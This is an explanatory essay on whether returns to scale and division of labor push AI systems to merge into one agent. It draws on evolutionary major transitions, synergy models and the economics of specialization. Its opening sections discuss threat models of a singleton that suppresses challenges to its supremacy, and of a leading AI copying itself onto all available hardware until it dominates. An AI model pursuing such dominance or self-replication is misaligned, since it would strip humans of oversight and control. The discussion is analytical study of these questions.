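# Returns to scale and division of labor as pressures toward unified AI systems

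## The argument that gains from joining favor one agent

Returns to scale and division of labor are two reasons why a group can accomplish more than its members could separately. Biologists use them to explain how single-celled organisms came to form animals and plants, and economists use them to explain why people work in firms. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to AI systems. If AI systems gain more from joining together than cells or people ever did, many systems might end up as one agent. Other writers expect many specialized systems to stay separate and get the same gains through exchange.

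Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. A joint gain may exist even if no particular arrangement is the best way to capture it, and an arrangement that captures it well may still break down. Evolution has produced examples of both.

### Major transitions in evolution

In a major evolutionary transition, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger individual. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995 with a list of eight transitions, ending with the rise of human societies with language. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that the eight had no common principle. Humans, for instance, did not become parts of a larger individual when they began to talk. Biologists have since turned to cases in which free-living organisms did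 become such parts.

The origin of animals is one of these cases. The ancestors of animals were single cells that could live apart after dividing. In an animal, the daughter cells stay attached, so the whole body descends from one fertilized egg and its cells carry nearly the same genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, so copies of its genes reach the next generation only if the animal breeds.

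All animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. The eukaryotic cell most likely arose when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. Both could originally live and reproduce alone. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with usable energy and cannot reproduce without the rest of the cell.

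*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a completed transition. The members must depend on one another, so that none can replicate outside the group, and conflict among them must be slight enough that the group behaves like a single organism with a single interest. Social aphids meet the second condition but fail the first, because their queens can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on the colony but fail the second condition, because 5 to 14 percent of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes much of their labor.

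In 1997, the biologist David Queller sorted the transitions into two routes. Fraternal transitions join close relatives, such as the cells of a body. Egalitarian transitions join unlike partners, such as the bacterium and the archaeon. In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, Queller later matched each route with its own initial advantage: economies of scale for relatives and division of labor for unlike partners. A clump of identical cells has no specialists at the start, so its first benefit has to come from numbers, for example from being too big for a predator to swallow. A bacterium and an archaeon already have different abilities when they meet. The two routes also restrain conflict differently, since relatives have a genetic stake in one another's success, while unlike partners have to rely on needing each other.

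Biologists usually divide a transition into two steps. First a cooperative group forms. Then the group becomes an individual, as its members specialize, lose the ability to live alone and evolve signals that coordinate the group. Many lineages took only the first step. The slime mold *Dictyostelium*, for example, spends most of its life as separate cells, which gather into a multicellular fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh. West and colleagues point out that the advantage of having several cell types may not explain why cells first clumped together, because the types came later.

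### Four economic terms

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in proportion. Returns are increasing if output grows by a larger proportion than the inputs, constant if it grows by the same proportion, and decreasing if it grows by a smaller one. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a worked example with invented numbers. Six programmers working alone produce a total of 21.8 units. In one firm they produce 29.8, so going from one programmer to six raises output about eightfold, and returns are increasing. A firm of twelve produces 57.2, less than the 59.6 that two firms of six would produce, so returns are decreasing between six and twelve.

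Economies of scale occur when the average cost per unit falls as output grows. They often accompany increasing returns but concern money, so a bulk discount on computer chips can create them even if output only grows in proportion to inputs. In AI they usually come from training. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how a developer pays a large sum before the first customer arrives and little for each customer afterwards. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to compute. The average cost per answer is then 11 cents over a billion answers and 1.1 cents over a hundred billion.

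In a division of labor, members of a group do different tasks and depend on one another's output. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live by photosynthesis, grow in groups where most cells photosynthesize and a few convert nitrogen into ammonia. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that converts nitrogen, so one cell can't easily do both jobs.

Coordination costs are the resources a group uses for communicating, supervising, bargaining, checking and resolving conflicts. Imas and colleagues compare two people writing software with a team of twenty split into subteams. The two people can both keep the whole design in mind and fix a mismatch immediately. Members of the larger team sit in meetings, lose details in handoffs and drift toward the aims of their own subteam. Economists have long treated such costs as a main reason firms stop growing.

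The general term for the benefit of joining is synergy, an effect that the parts could not produce separately. In the example of the six programmers, the surplus from joining is 8 units (29.8 minus 21.8).

### What "unified" can mean

People who predict unified AI may mean AI systems with the same weights, the same owner, the same goals or one decision procedure. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, and whoever holds them can copy them exactly. An instance is one running copy of a model.

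Two rival airlines could download the same freely available model and each assign an instance to bargain over airport slots. The instances would have identical weights but serve owners with opposed aims, and each would decide for itself which offers to accept. Even inside one laboratory, copies do not automatically act as a unit. Imas and colleagues report that, in OpenAI researchers' experience, agents trained together easily settle into working independently, without dividing the labor.

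AI systems can also have the same owner without forming one agent. A company may own a tutoring model and a separately trained model that bids for advertising space. The two share no weights, one is trained to help pupils progress and the other to buy advertisements cheaply, and no program makes choices for both.

Ten charities in ten countries, each with a different model of its own, might share the goal of reducing malaria deaths worldwide. Only that goal connects them, and two may send nets to the same village because neither knew the other's plans.

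A single decision procedure can also bind systems that differ in every other respect. Rival power companies can each run their own bidding model for their own profit and agree in advance to let the grid operator's program decide which plants run each hour. They share a procedure only for that decision. Unity in living things can also be partial. West and colleagues note that a colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* acts as one unit when it forages, while its queen and workers are in open conflict over the ratio of male to female offspring.

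What counts as "one agent" is disputed. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) accepts as candidates even groups with no leader and no common objective, such as a market of buyers and sellers. A stricter definition makes the argument easier to test. Here, merger means that agents join under one decision procedure with one set of goals and cannot leave at will. Trade is exchange between agents that keep their own goals and resources and remain free to leave. The power companies fall between the two because they have a common procedure but separate goals.

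In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) distinguishes two ways that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind, might merge. Different AGIs might combine their utility functions, which rank outcomes numerically by preference. Alternatively, one AGI might spread by copying, with every copy loyal to the same person. The second way requires no explicit utility functions and no bargaining between separate AGIs.

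The term "singleton" describes the largest possible union, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes such an agency as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom adds that a singleton could contain a vast number of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal state does, and could even arise because all advanced cultures came to accept the same values. A singleton could therefore allow a great deal of trade below the top level. A merged agent that ran the whole shipping industry and nothing else would not be a singleton.

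### The argument in four premises

Different authors supply different parts of the argument, which in full has four premises:

1. Joining yields a surplus.
2. For AI systems the surplus is large and keeps growing with size.
3. Merger captures the surplus better than trade does.
4. The union is stable, and nothing stops its growth short of one agent.

If all four premises hold, AI systems face lasting pressure to become one agent. The first two are about the gain from joining, the third is about the arrangement that captures this gain, and the fourth is about what happens to that arrangement over time.

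A test of the first premise compares the same units alone and together. For cells, it might compare the survival of clumps and single cells when a predator is present. For AI, it might compare several instances with one instance that has the same total computing power, since otherwise the group's advantage could come from extra computation rather than from joining. Models of synergy address the separate question of when a surplus of a given size is enough for cooperation to spread.

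The second premise concerns how the gains from joining change as a group grows. A surplus at six members doesn't guarantee a further one at six thousand, so the relevant evidence includes training budgets, measurements of how ability rises with computing power, and trials that add more and more AI instances to a task. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that a firm can duplicate an improvement in data or algorithms across all its agents, which is one reason to expect large gains. The essay *AGIs as collectives* adds that a developer with one capable system has strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. In the model of Imas and colleagues, the outcome depends on how well agents coordinate. Below a threshold, output per worker peaks at some firm size and then declines. Above it, output per worker rises without end, and a single giant firm takes over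 production where demand is large enough. They call it an empirical question whether and when AI will cross that threshold.

A giant firm has only common ownership, and the third premise requires more than that. Dai's case for it starts from the inefficiencies that arise when people in an organization want different things. They withhold information, bosses must monitor subordinates, and some worthwhile deals never happen because neither side can trust the other's account of the goods. Copies with one loyalty would avoid nearly all of this, although they could still waste effort through ignorance, as the malaria charities did. Dai also mentions a gain from merging monopolies. If one company controls a chip and another the service that runs on it, each adds a markup, and customers who would have paid the true cost go without. A joint owner can supply itself with chips at cost and sell more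 of the service. That saving requires a common owner and would arise even if the AI systems involved had nothing in common.

On the side of trade, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes many specialized, inexpensive agents, with software routers that send each task to a suitable one. It leaves open which situations favor market-like competition and which favor tightly aligned collectives. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also draw on the major transitions, but they expect societies of interacting agents and reject the idea of a single mind. The most useful evidence comes from cases where partners obtained a similar gain under different arrangements. Mitochondria fused with their hosts, while the bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen stayed separate, and the plants give more resources to the strains that cooperate more.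 Firms face a comparable choice when they decide whether to make a component or buy it, or whether to train their own model or rent access to someone else's.

The fourth premise contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the union holds together. Biologists and economists study this by asking what each member could gain by cheating or leaving. A large joint gain may not be enough to keep the members together. West and colleagues conclude that a greater benefit from cooperation cannot by itself make up for low relatedness in a major transition. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

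The other claim is that growth continues until one agent remains. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports this claim by arguing that a leading AI can run perfect copies of itself on all available hardware, so small differences in intelligence between rival systems compound until one may dominate. Dai expects that a country that put its whole economy under one AGI could outcompete countries that refused. Testing the claim would require evidence of how leads change over time, for instance whether the gap between the best AI developer and its nearest rivals widens or closes. Biology offers no precedent for a single remaining agent. The transition to animal life ended with many animals, each a union of cells, competing with one another.

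## Synergy as a cause of cooperation in evolution

The synergism hypothesis holds that genes, cells and animals came to cooperate because of the synergy that cooperation produced. Peter Corning proposed it in a 1983 book. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry reached the same conclusion independently in their 1995 book on the major transitions in evolution, and Corning and Szathmáry described the idea together in *Synergistic selection* (2015).

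Natural selection has no foresight, so a benefit can explain why cooperation evolved only if it affects who leaves offspring. A lone hyena can't separate a wildebeest calf from its mother, but a pair can, because one hyena occupies the mother while the other catches the calf. If some hyenas inherit a tendency to hunt in pairs, they eat better, raise more young and pass the tendency on. *The Synergism Hypothesis* (Corning, 1998) compares this process to a market, where manufacturers make more of whatever sells.

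In Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's example, an individual can raise two offspring alone and a group of *n* individuals can raise 3*n*, so individuals do better by cooperating. The example assumes that the members share equally and that nobody shirks. Most of the difficulties with the hypothesis arise when those assumptions fail.

### Kinds of synergy

Synergy takes many forms. The examples below come from field studies and experiments that Corning (1996), in *The Co-Operative Gene*, collected from other biologists.

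| Kind of synergy | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale | Myxobacteria feed in a mass and pool their digestive enzymes, which lets them consume much larger prey than a few cells could. |
| Threshold | Young ravens in groups of nine or more are much likelier than smaller groups to get past the adults defending a carcass. |
| Complementary abilities | Honeyguide birds lead Boran honey hunters in Kenya to bees' nests, which cuts the average search from 8.9 hours to 3.2. |
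| Division of labor | In the ant *Colobopsis nipponicus*, large workers keep raiders out by plugging the nest entrances with their heads. |
| Mutual enhancement | Hemoglobin has four units that bind oxygen, and when one binds it, the others bind it more readily. |
| Shared heat | Emperor penguins that huddle in winter use 20 to 50 percent less energy. |
| Shared information | In larger prairie dog colonies each animal spends less time watching for predators, yet the colony detects them better. |
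| Shared risk | The young of some wasps need care for longer than one adult lives, so a lone mother would usually fail. |

The same behavior can help in one setting and harm in another. Emperor penguins have no reason to huddle in summer. Barn swallows breed better in small groups than in large ones, where parasites are more common.

### Maynard Smith's model

Cooperation may not spread even when it benefits a pair. Maynard Smith made this point with a simple model, to which Corning and Szathmáry add numbers. Individuals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates by helping its partner or defects by not helping. Everyone starts with a fitness of 2, which can stand for the number of offspring. Helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. When both help, each also receives a bonus, set at either 0 or 2.

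| Fitness of an individual that | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| defects | 2 | 4 |
| cooperates, bonus 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cooperates, bonus 2 | 1 | 5 |

Without the bonus, a defector gets 4 instead of 3 from a cooperating partner and 2 instead of 1 from a defecting one. Defecting is always better by 1, the amount a cooperator gives up to help. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A population of cooperators would average 3 and a population of defectors averages 2, so joining yields a surplus, but selection removes the cooperators and the surplus is lost.

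With the bonus, the better choice depends on the partner. It pays to cooperate with a cooperator (5 against 4) and to defect against a defector (2 against 1). Let *p* be the share of the population that cooperates, and let pairs form at random. Then the average fitnesses are:

- cooperator: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*
- defector: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Cooperators do better when 1 + 4*p* > 2 + 2*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. They take over above that point and die out below it.

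In general the threshold is *c*/*s*, the cost of helping divided by the bonus. A bonus of 10 would lower it to one cooperator in ten. The threshold never reaches zero, however large the bonus, because a single cooperator among defectors bears the cost and gets no bonus. A large enough synergy can therefore explain why cooperation lasts once it is common, but not how it became common.

### How relatives help cooperation start

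One way past the threshold is assortment, in which cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. This happens easily among relatives. If siblings stay near their birthplace, a cooperator's neighbors have often inherited the tendency to cooperate too.

Suppose each individual meets a partner of its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population. While cooperators are very rare, a random partner is almost certainly a defector. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability of about *r*, and its average fitness is 2 − *c* + *r*(*b* + *s*), where *b* is the benefit of receiving help. Defectors nearly always meet defectors and get 2. Rare cooperators therefore spread if

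*r*(*b* + *s*) > *c*

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, *r* must exceed 1/2 if there is no bonus, but only 1/4 if the bonus is 2. Among full siblings *r* is usually 1/2, so without the bonus, a rare cooperator that meets its siblings does only as well as the defectors. With the bonus, it averages a payoff of 3, compared with 2 for the defectors.

When the bonus is zero, the condition becomes *rb* > *c*. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, and use it to explain why animals make sacrifices for their relatives.

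The bonus also helps cooperation persist. Once cooperators make up more than half the population, the bonus lets them win even if they mix at random. Without it, they always need an *r* above 1/2, and defection returns if the young begin to scatter and mix. Corning and Szathmáry conclude that kinship may establish cooperation that then continues without kinship or punishment. According to Corning, Maynard Smith introduced "synergistic selection" in 1982 to explain altruism between non-relatives, but in a 1989 textbook he applied it to cooperation in general and suggested that relatedness helps mainly at the start.

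### Rowing and sculling

Whether a real partnership resembles the version with the bonus depends on how the partners' efforts combine. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry compared two boats. In the sculling boat, two men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars. If one slacks off, the other can still get them across the river. In the rowing boat, each man has a single oar on his own side, so if one stops, the boat goes in circles and neither man gets across. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the rowing boat was the better picture of how cooperation evolves, and that fascination with the Prisoner's Dilemma might have led biologists to overestimate its importance.

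However, the game depends on what the men gain by crossing as well as on the number of oars. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) imagines two men in a boat, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner waiting on the far shore. Each would row alone, and each would also join in if the other were rowing, because they would get home sooner. Skyrms calls this Prisoner's Delight. Without the dinner, the same two men can face a Prisoner's Dilemma. With one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Neither man gains by stopping if both are rowing, or by starting if neither is. Maynard Smith's model with the bonus has the same structure.

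Competition between groups can also make sculling more like rowing. If two scullers are racing another crew, as Corning supposes, one who slacks off may lose the race for himself as well as for his partner. This effect probably weakens in large groups, where one member's effort matters less. Corning's example of a school of herring suggests this, since removing one fish might barely change the others' chances of escaping a barracuda.

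### Corporate goods

Partners must also divide what they produce. Corning and Szathmáry use the term "corporate goods" for benefits that participants produce jointly and can split in different ways, such as the meat from a large animal or the sales receipts of Adam Smith's pin factory. By contrast, one individual's use of a public good leaves no less for the others. An alarm call is close to a public good, since any number of animals can hear it.

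For a partnership of this kind to last, the total benefit must exceed the total cost, and each participant must come out ahead after paying its own costs. Something must also keep the participants from defecting. Corning and Szathmáry list four possibilities, any of which may be enough:

- Cheating ruins the joint product, as in the rowing boat.
- No participant has a better option elsewhere.
- The others can withhold a defector's share.
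- The others can punish a defector in some other way, for instance by expelling it.

Suppose two hunters each catch 2 kilograms of meat a day when alone, but a total of 9 kilograms when they hunt together. If the stronger hunter takes 8 kilograms, the weaker one gets 1 and would do better alone. The partnership more than doubles the total catch, yet it will break up unless the stronger hunter offers a larger share or can prevent the weaker one from leaving.

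### The stochastic corrector model

Partners that can't survive without each other may still destroy the partnership by competing inside it. Szathmáry and Demeter explored this danger in 1987 with the stochastic corrector model, which concerns the time before the first true cells. In the model, two kinds of RNA molecule, A and B, each copy themselves, and together they run the chemistry that supplies the building blocks for copying. If either is missing, the supply stops. A copies itself faster than B.

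In a well-mixed pool, B disappears. The review *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* explains why with an equation for the growth of each kind of molecule:

growth of kind *i* = *rᵢ* × *xᵢ* × *M* − outflow

Here *rᵢ* is the molecule's copying rate (not relatedness), *xᵢ* is its amount and *M* is the supply of building blocks. A shortage of building blocks slows A and B in the same proportion, so A still multiplies faster. If A multiplies 1.1 times as fast as B in each round of copying, equal numbers become a ratio of about 117 to 1 after fifty rounds. Eventually the last B is lost, and then A dies out as well. A's need for B does not slow A down, because every molecule in the pool draws on the same supply, including those that crowd B out.

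The model prevents this by enclosing the molecules in small vesicles, which are bubbles with a fatty membrane. Vesicles with a good mixture of A and B grow faster than others. When a vesicle reaches a certain size, it splits, and its molecules go to the two daughters at random.

Suppose a vesicle with four A and two B gives three molecules to each daughter. In three splits out of five, both daughters receive two A and one B, the same mixture as the parent. In the other two, one daughter receives three A and can't grow, while the other receives one A and two B, a larger share of B than the parent had. Chance has then restored some of the share that B lost to competition inside the vesicle, and selection between vesicles can favor the daughter with more B. A vesicle with four thousand A and two thousand B would give both daughters almost exactly its own mixture, so selection would have little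 variation to act on. The vesicles must therefore be small. They must also split before A has crowded out B, and exchange few molecules with one another.

Some evidence suggests that the mechanism can work. The review cites a calculation by Hubai and Kun in which about 100 different genes could survive together in a simple protocell. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* describes a 2016 experiment by Matsumura and colleagues as the first laboratory illustration of such ideas, although the compartments in the experiment were temporary.

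The conditions are demanding, though. In the simulations of *Horizontal transfer between loose compartments stabilizes replication of fragmented ribozymes*, compartments rescued mutually dependent molecules only if the compartments' size and number stayed within strict limits. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* reports that vesicles could start from a random pool of molecules if they needed three to five kinds. Larger sets survived only when the vesicles took them from communities that had already developed on mineral surfaces.

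On such a surface the partners can persist without a membrane. The molecules barely move, so a patch that loses A or B runs out of building blocks and dies, and molecules from nearby patches that still have both spread into the space. Keeping the damage local protects the partnership in both settings.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

Critics can object that the hypothesis is too broad to be proved wrong. Corning counts avalanches and superconductivity as synergy, and his definition covers harmful and neutral effects as well as useful ones. Synergy defined this way will turn up wherever things interact, so finding it proves little. Corning replies that natural selection is also an umbrella term without a single decisive test. Biologists test particular claims about natural selection, and he proposes to do the same for synergy by removing a part from a system, comparing groups with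 individuals, and building game-theory models.

This is a fair reply, but some of the methods are more informative than others. Removing a part shows whether the others depend on it now, but may not show why they joined. Corning himself describes how bacterial parasites infected a strain of amoeba in a laboratory. After 18 months the two had come to benefit each other, and after ten years neither could live alone. Removing the bacteria at that point would have suggested a vital partnership, even though the relationship began as an infection.

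In one breeding season among southern sea lions, 1 of 143 pups born in colonies died, while 60 percent of the 57 pups born to solitary pairs did. Colonies protected pups from attacks by young males and separation from their mothers. But pairs that breed alone may also be weaker or less experienced, so the comparison could overstate the benefit of breeding in a colony.

The hypothesis is most convincing where it can be tested, as with cooperative hunting. If synergy causes animals to hunt together, they should do so mainly where each gets more food than it would alone. Packer and Ruttan found this pattern when they reanalyzed 28 studies covering 60 species. Evidence that many species got less food by hunting together would have counted against the hypothesis, unless the animals were gathering for another reason, such as protection from predators.

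### Synergy and relatedness

Another dispute is whether synergy replaces relatedness as an explanation of cooperation. Corning (2025), in a restatement also titled *The Synergism Hypothesis*, writes that cooperation among unrelated individuals "utterly contradicts" inclusive fitness theory, which grew out of Hamilton's rule. There are certainly many cases of such cooperation. Vampire bats die if they go two nights without feeding, and in a ten-year study they shared blood with both relatives and non-relatives. Another study found that relatedness had no bearing on whether female lions hunted in groups.

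But inclusive fitness theory also allows strangers to cooperate when each of them gains, because it counts an animal's own offspring as well as its effect on relatives. In Maynard Smith's model with the bonus, an unrelated individual in a population of cooperators gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. The bats fit the theory too, since recipients usually returned the favor later and relatedness still made sharing more likely. Corning and Szathmáry's earlier position, that synergy is compatible with selection through relatives, fits the evidence better.

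Cooperation needs relatedness, or something that has the same effect, when helpers get nothing back from their own help. A molecule that adds to a shared supply of building blocks uses some of them itself, so it can persist even when local groups form at random. A molecule that copies other molecules can't copy itself, so all its help goes to others. Random groups aren't enough to protect it from cheats, and it survives only if its copies stay close together or if whole groups reproduce and compete, as vesicles do.

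Part of the disagreement is mathematical. The simple form of Hamilton's rule must be modified when there is synergy, as with the added *s* in the condition above. A more general statistical version always holds but can't predict what will happen. Corning and Szathmáry add that nobody can translate the stochastic corrector model into a kin-selection model that predicts how the vesicles will evolve.

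None of this contradicts West and colleagues' conclusion that larger benefits can't make up for low relatedness in a major transition, because unrelated lions and bats that cooperate still each breed for themselves.

Corning and Szathmáry accept that synergy is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation and complex organization. The members must also coordinate, repair errors and deal with cheats. Their clearest example is a pair of molecules in which A helps to copy B and B helps to copy A, so the system can't grow unless both are present. If a mutant of A still benefits from B, does little or nothing to help copy B, and replicates faster than A, it displaces A in a well-mixed pool. B then loses its helper, and the whole system dies out.

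## When it pays to specialize

Economists analyzed division of labor long before biologists did. The best-known example is in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith wrote that a workman untrained in pin-making and unfamiliar with its machinery might make one pin a day and certainly couldn't make twenty. Ten men who divided the 18 steps among themselves made about 48,000 pins a day (Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, *Group Transformation*, 2022).

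That is 4,800 pins per man, at least 240 times the novice's output. Specialization can't account for the whole difference, because the novice also lacks training and experience with the machines. A fairer comparison would be with an experienced pin-maker who used the same machines and did every step alone, but Smith gives no figure for such a worker.

*The Division of Labor*, the chapter with the pin-making example, gives three reasons why specializing raises output. Workers who repeat one operation become more skilled at it, they lose no time switching between kinds of work, and people invent machines that let one person do the work of many.

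Specialization is also risky because the workers depend on each other. Doulcier and colleagues point out that if one of the 18 kinds of specialist is missing, the others produce no pins. A worker who knows every step makes few pins but can make them alone.

### Accelerating returns

Biologists usually describe the advantage of specializing with a curve that relates effort to results. Returns accelerate if doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. *Losing out to improve group fitness* (Kramer and Kümmerli, 2021) connects accelerating returns with Smith's point about skill.

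Practice is only one possible reason that specialization pays. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, mention tasks that need a lot of setup and tasks that interfere with each other, as photosynthesis and nitrogen conversion do in cyanobacteria. If a task takes two hours to set up, a worker gets two useful hours out of four and six out of eight, so doubling the time triples the output. Two workers who each split an eight-hour day between two such tasks together put four useful hours into each task. If each worker takes one task, each task gets six.

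The same reasoning applies to cells, whose two basic tasks are surviving and reproducing. Take a group of two cells. Each cell puts a share *e* of its effort into reproduction and the rest into survival. Its fecundity, or capacity to produce offspring, is *e*^*a*, and its viability, or contribution to survival, is (1 − *e*)^*a*. The exponent *a* sets the shape of the returns, which accelerate if *a* is above 1 and diminish if it is below 1. The fitness of the group is

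total fecundity × total viability

The survival and fertility totals multiply because a group that can't survive or can't reproduce leaves no offspring. Generalists split their effort equally between the two tasks, while each specialist does only one.

| Exponent *a* | Fitness of two generalists | Fitness of two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
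| 0.5 | 1.41 × 1.41 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

If returns accelerate so that half the effort yields only a quarter of the result, generalists who split their effort between two tasks do both badly. Specialists waste much of their effort if returns diminish so that half of it would yield about 71 percent of the result.

### Germ and soma

Biologists call the cells that specialize in reproduction the germ line and the cells that keep the body alive the soma. Much of the theory about how the two separated comes from studies of the volvocine algae, a family of green algae that swim by beating whiplike flagella. Their cells can't divide while they have flagella, so the single-celled *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* absorbs its flagella and stops swimming whenever it reproduces. Its relative *Volvox carteri* can swim and reproduce at the same time because about 2,000 of its cells keep their flagella for life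 and never divide, while a few cells without flagella do all the reproducing.

Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, modeled this change. The model resembles the two-cell example, except that it averages the cells' contributions instead of adding them, and it leads to a simple equation:

group fitness = average cell fitness − covariance of fecundity and viability

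A cell's fitness is its fecundity times its viability. If the cells that are good at one task are poor at the other, the covariance is negative, so subtracting it raises the group's fitness. For two specialists with *a* = 2, the average cell fitness is zero because each cell lacks one of the two abilities, but the covariance is −0.25, so the group's fitness is 0.25. For two generalists, the covariance is zero and the group's fitness is only 0.0625.

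Michod then simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, starting with random levels of reproductive effort. When returns accelerated, the cells had specialized completely after 100 generations. Cells living alone never specialized, and their best possible fitness was about half that of the specialized groups. With constant or diminishing returns, grouped cells ended up with the same mixed effort as solitary ones.

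An experiment with *Chlamydomonas* suggests that the required kind of trade-off can evolve quickly. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes ten lines of the alga that lived with rotifers, a microscopic predator. Within about 500 generations, the algae evolved heritable growth in groups, with accelerating returns in the trade-off between survival and reproduction. This supports the model's starting condition, but the experiment did not test the later appearance of germ and soma.

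### Specializing without accelerating returns

Accelerating returns are one of three routes to specialization that Claus Rueffler, Joachim Hermisson and Günter Wagner set out in *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor* (2012). Cooper and colleagues found the same three when they modeled groups of helper cells and reproductive cells.

Specialization can also arise from differences that already exist. Back teeth can press harder than front teeth because they sit closer to the jaw joint, so it makes sense for them to do the grinding even if returns diminish. Cells in a group may similarly differ if some get more light or have more neighbors.

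The remaining route to specialization is for most of the helpers' output to go to reproductive cells. Help is worth more to a cell that reproduces a lot, and a cell that gets more help can reproduce more, so the two kinds of specialist can raise each other's value enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

*Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* (Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues, 2020) showed how the shape of a group can direct help in this way. In their model, a cell shares viability only with the cells attached to it. It can't share fecundity, because two cells can't each get halfway to dividing and combine their progress into one division. The group's fitness is therefore the sum, over all cells, of each cell's fecundity times its viability after sharing.

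Suppose four cells form a ring, with *a* = 1, and each cell divides its viability equally among itself and its two neighbors. If all four are generalists, each with a fecundity and viability of 1/2, each cell's fitness is 1/4 and the group's is 1. If helpers and reproductive cells alternate around the ring, each reproductive cell gets 1/3 of a unit of viability from each of its two helpers, so its fitness is 2/3 and the group's is 4/3.

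If all four cells were attached to one another, each helper would keep a quarter of its output, give a quarter to the other helper and send only half to the reproductive cells. The group's fitness would be 1, no better than with generalists. In the ring, the helpers have no contact with each other, so two-thirds of their output reaches the reproductive cells.

This advantage survives moderately diminishing returns. With *a* = 0.9, specialists in the ring still score 1.33, compared with 1.15 for generalists. Generalists overtake them when *a* falls below about 0.79. Yanni and colleagues also simulated random networks and found that specialization most readily gave an advantage when cells had some connections but not many. Sparse networks like these are common in simple organisms. Red algae formed single-file filaments 1.2 billion years ago, and yeast in the laboratory readily evolves into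 branching clusters.

Cooper and colleagues accept the result but dispute how much it explains. They show that sparse connections aren't necessary. Even in a fully mixed group, specialization can be advantageous without accelerating returns if a helper's work benefits the average neighbor more than the helper itself. In an extreme case, the stalk cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* help other cells disperse and get no benefit themselves.

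Their more serious objection is that cells have to coordinate their roles. In the ring, for example, helpers and reproductive cells must alternate. Suppose each cell in the two-cell group takes a role at random. Half the time both cells take the same role and the group's fitness is zero, so average fitness falls from 1 to 0.5. That is still higher than the generalists' fitness of 0.25 when *a* = 2, but lower than their fitness of 1 when *a* = 1. Cooper and colleagues show that when roles are random, selection never favors division of labor without accelerating returns, whatever the group's structure.

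Some cyanobacteria coordinate by using signals between cells to determine which cells will convert nitrogen. But such signals might not have existed before there were roles to assign. Cooper and colleagues therefore think that accelerating returns more likely explain how specialization began in this case, and that coordination evolved afterwards. They leave open the possibility that early cells used a simpler cue, such as how many neighbors they had.

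The first social insects may have faced similar problems. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) lists poor coordination and badly matched partners among the obstacles to specialization in ancestral bees and wasps. If one female gathers food for ten larvae but her partner lays only five eggs, half the food is wasted.

### The cost of switching tasks

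Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, to test Smith's point about lost time (*Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, 2012). *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms* (Goldsby, 2011) describes the experiment in detail.

Each group consisted of genetically identical programs. The programs could perform nine logic tasks, each drawing on its own limited resource, so a group gathered resources fastest by doing all nine. A group that had collected 500 units produced a new group, which replaced another. Generalists and specialists could both reach this quota. Switching tasks took a program an extra 0, 25 or 50 cycles of processing time, and the experimenters ran 50 trials at each level.

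The study measured division of labor by calculating how much an organism's identity revealed about which task it was doing. The score is zero if every organism does the same mixture of tasks. It averaged 0.49 when switching tasks caused no delay, 0.79 when the delay was 25 cycles, and 1.09 when it was 50. Groups did five or six kinds of task regardless of the delay, so the score rose because members specialized more, not because groups did a wider range of tasks.

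Switching costs weren't the only cause of specialization. When Goldsby doubled the quota to 1,000 units, groups reached a score of 0.76 even with free switching, and a switching cost of 25 cycles made no statistically significant difference. The resources present at the start no longer covered the quota, so groups had to collect new supplies of every kind as they arrived, which made doing several tasks at once an advantage in itself.

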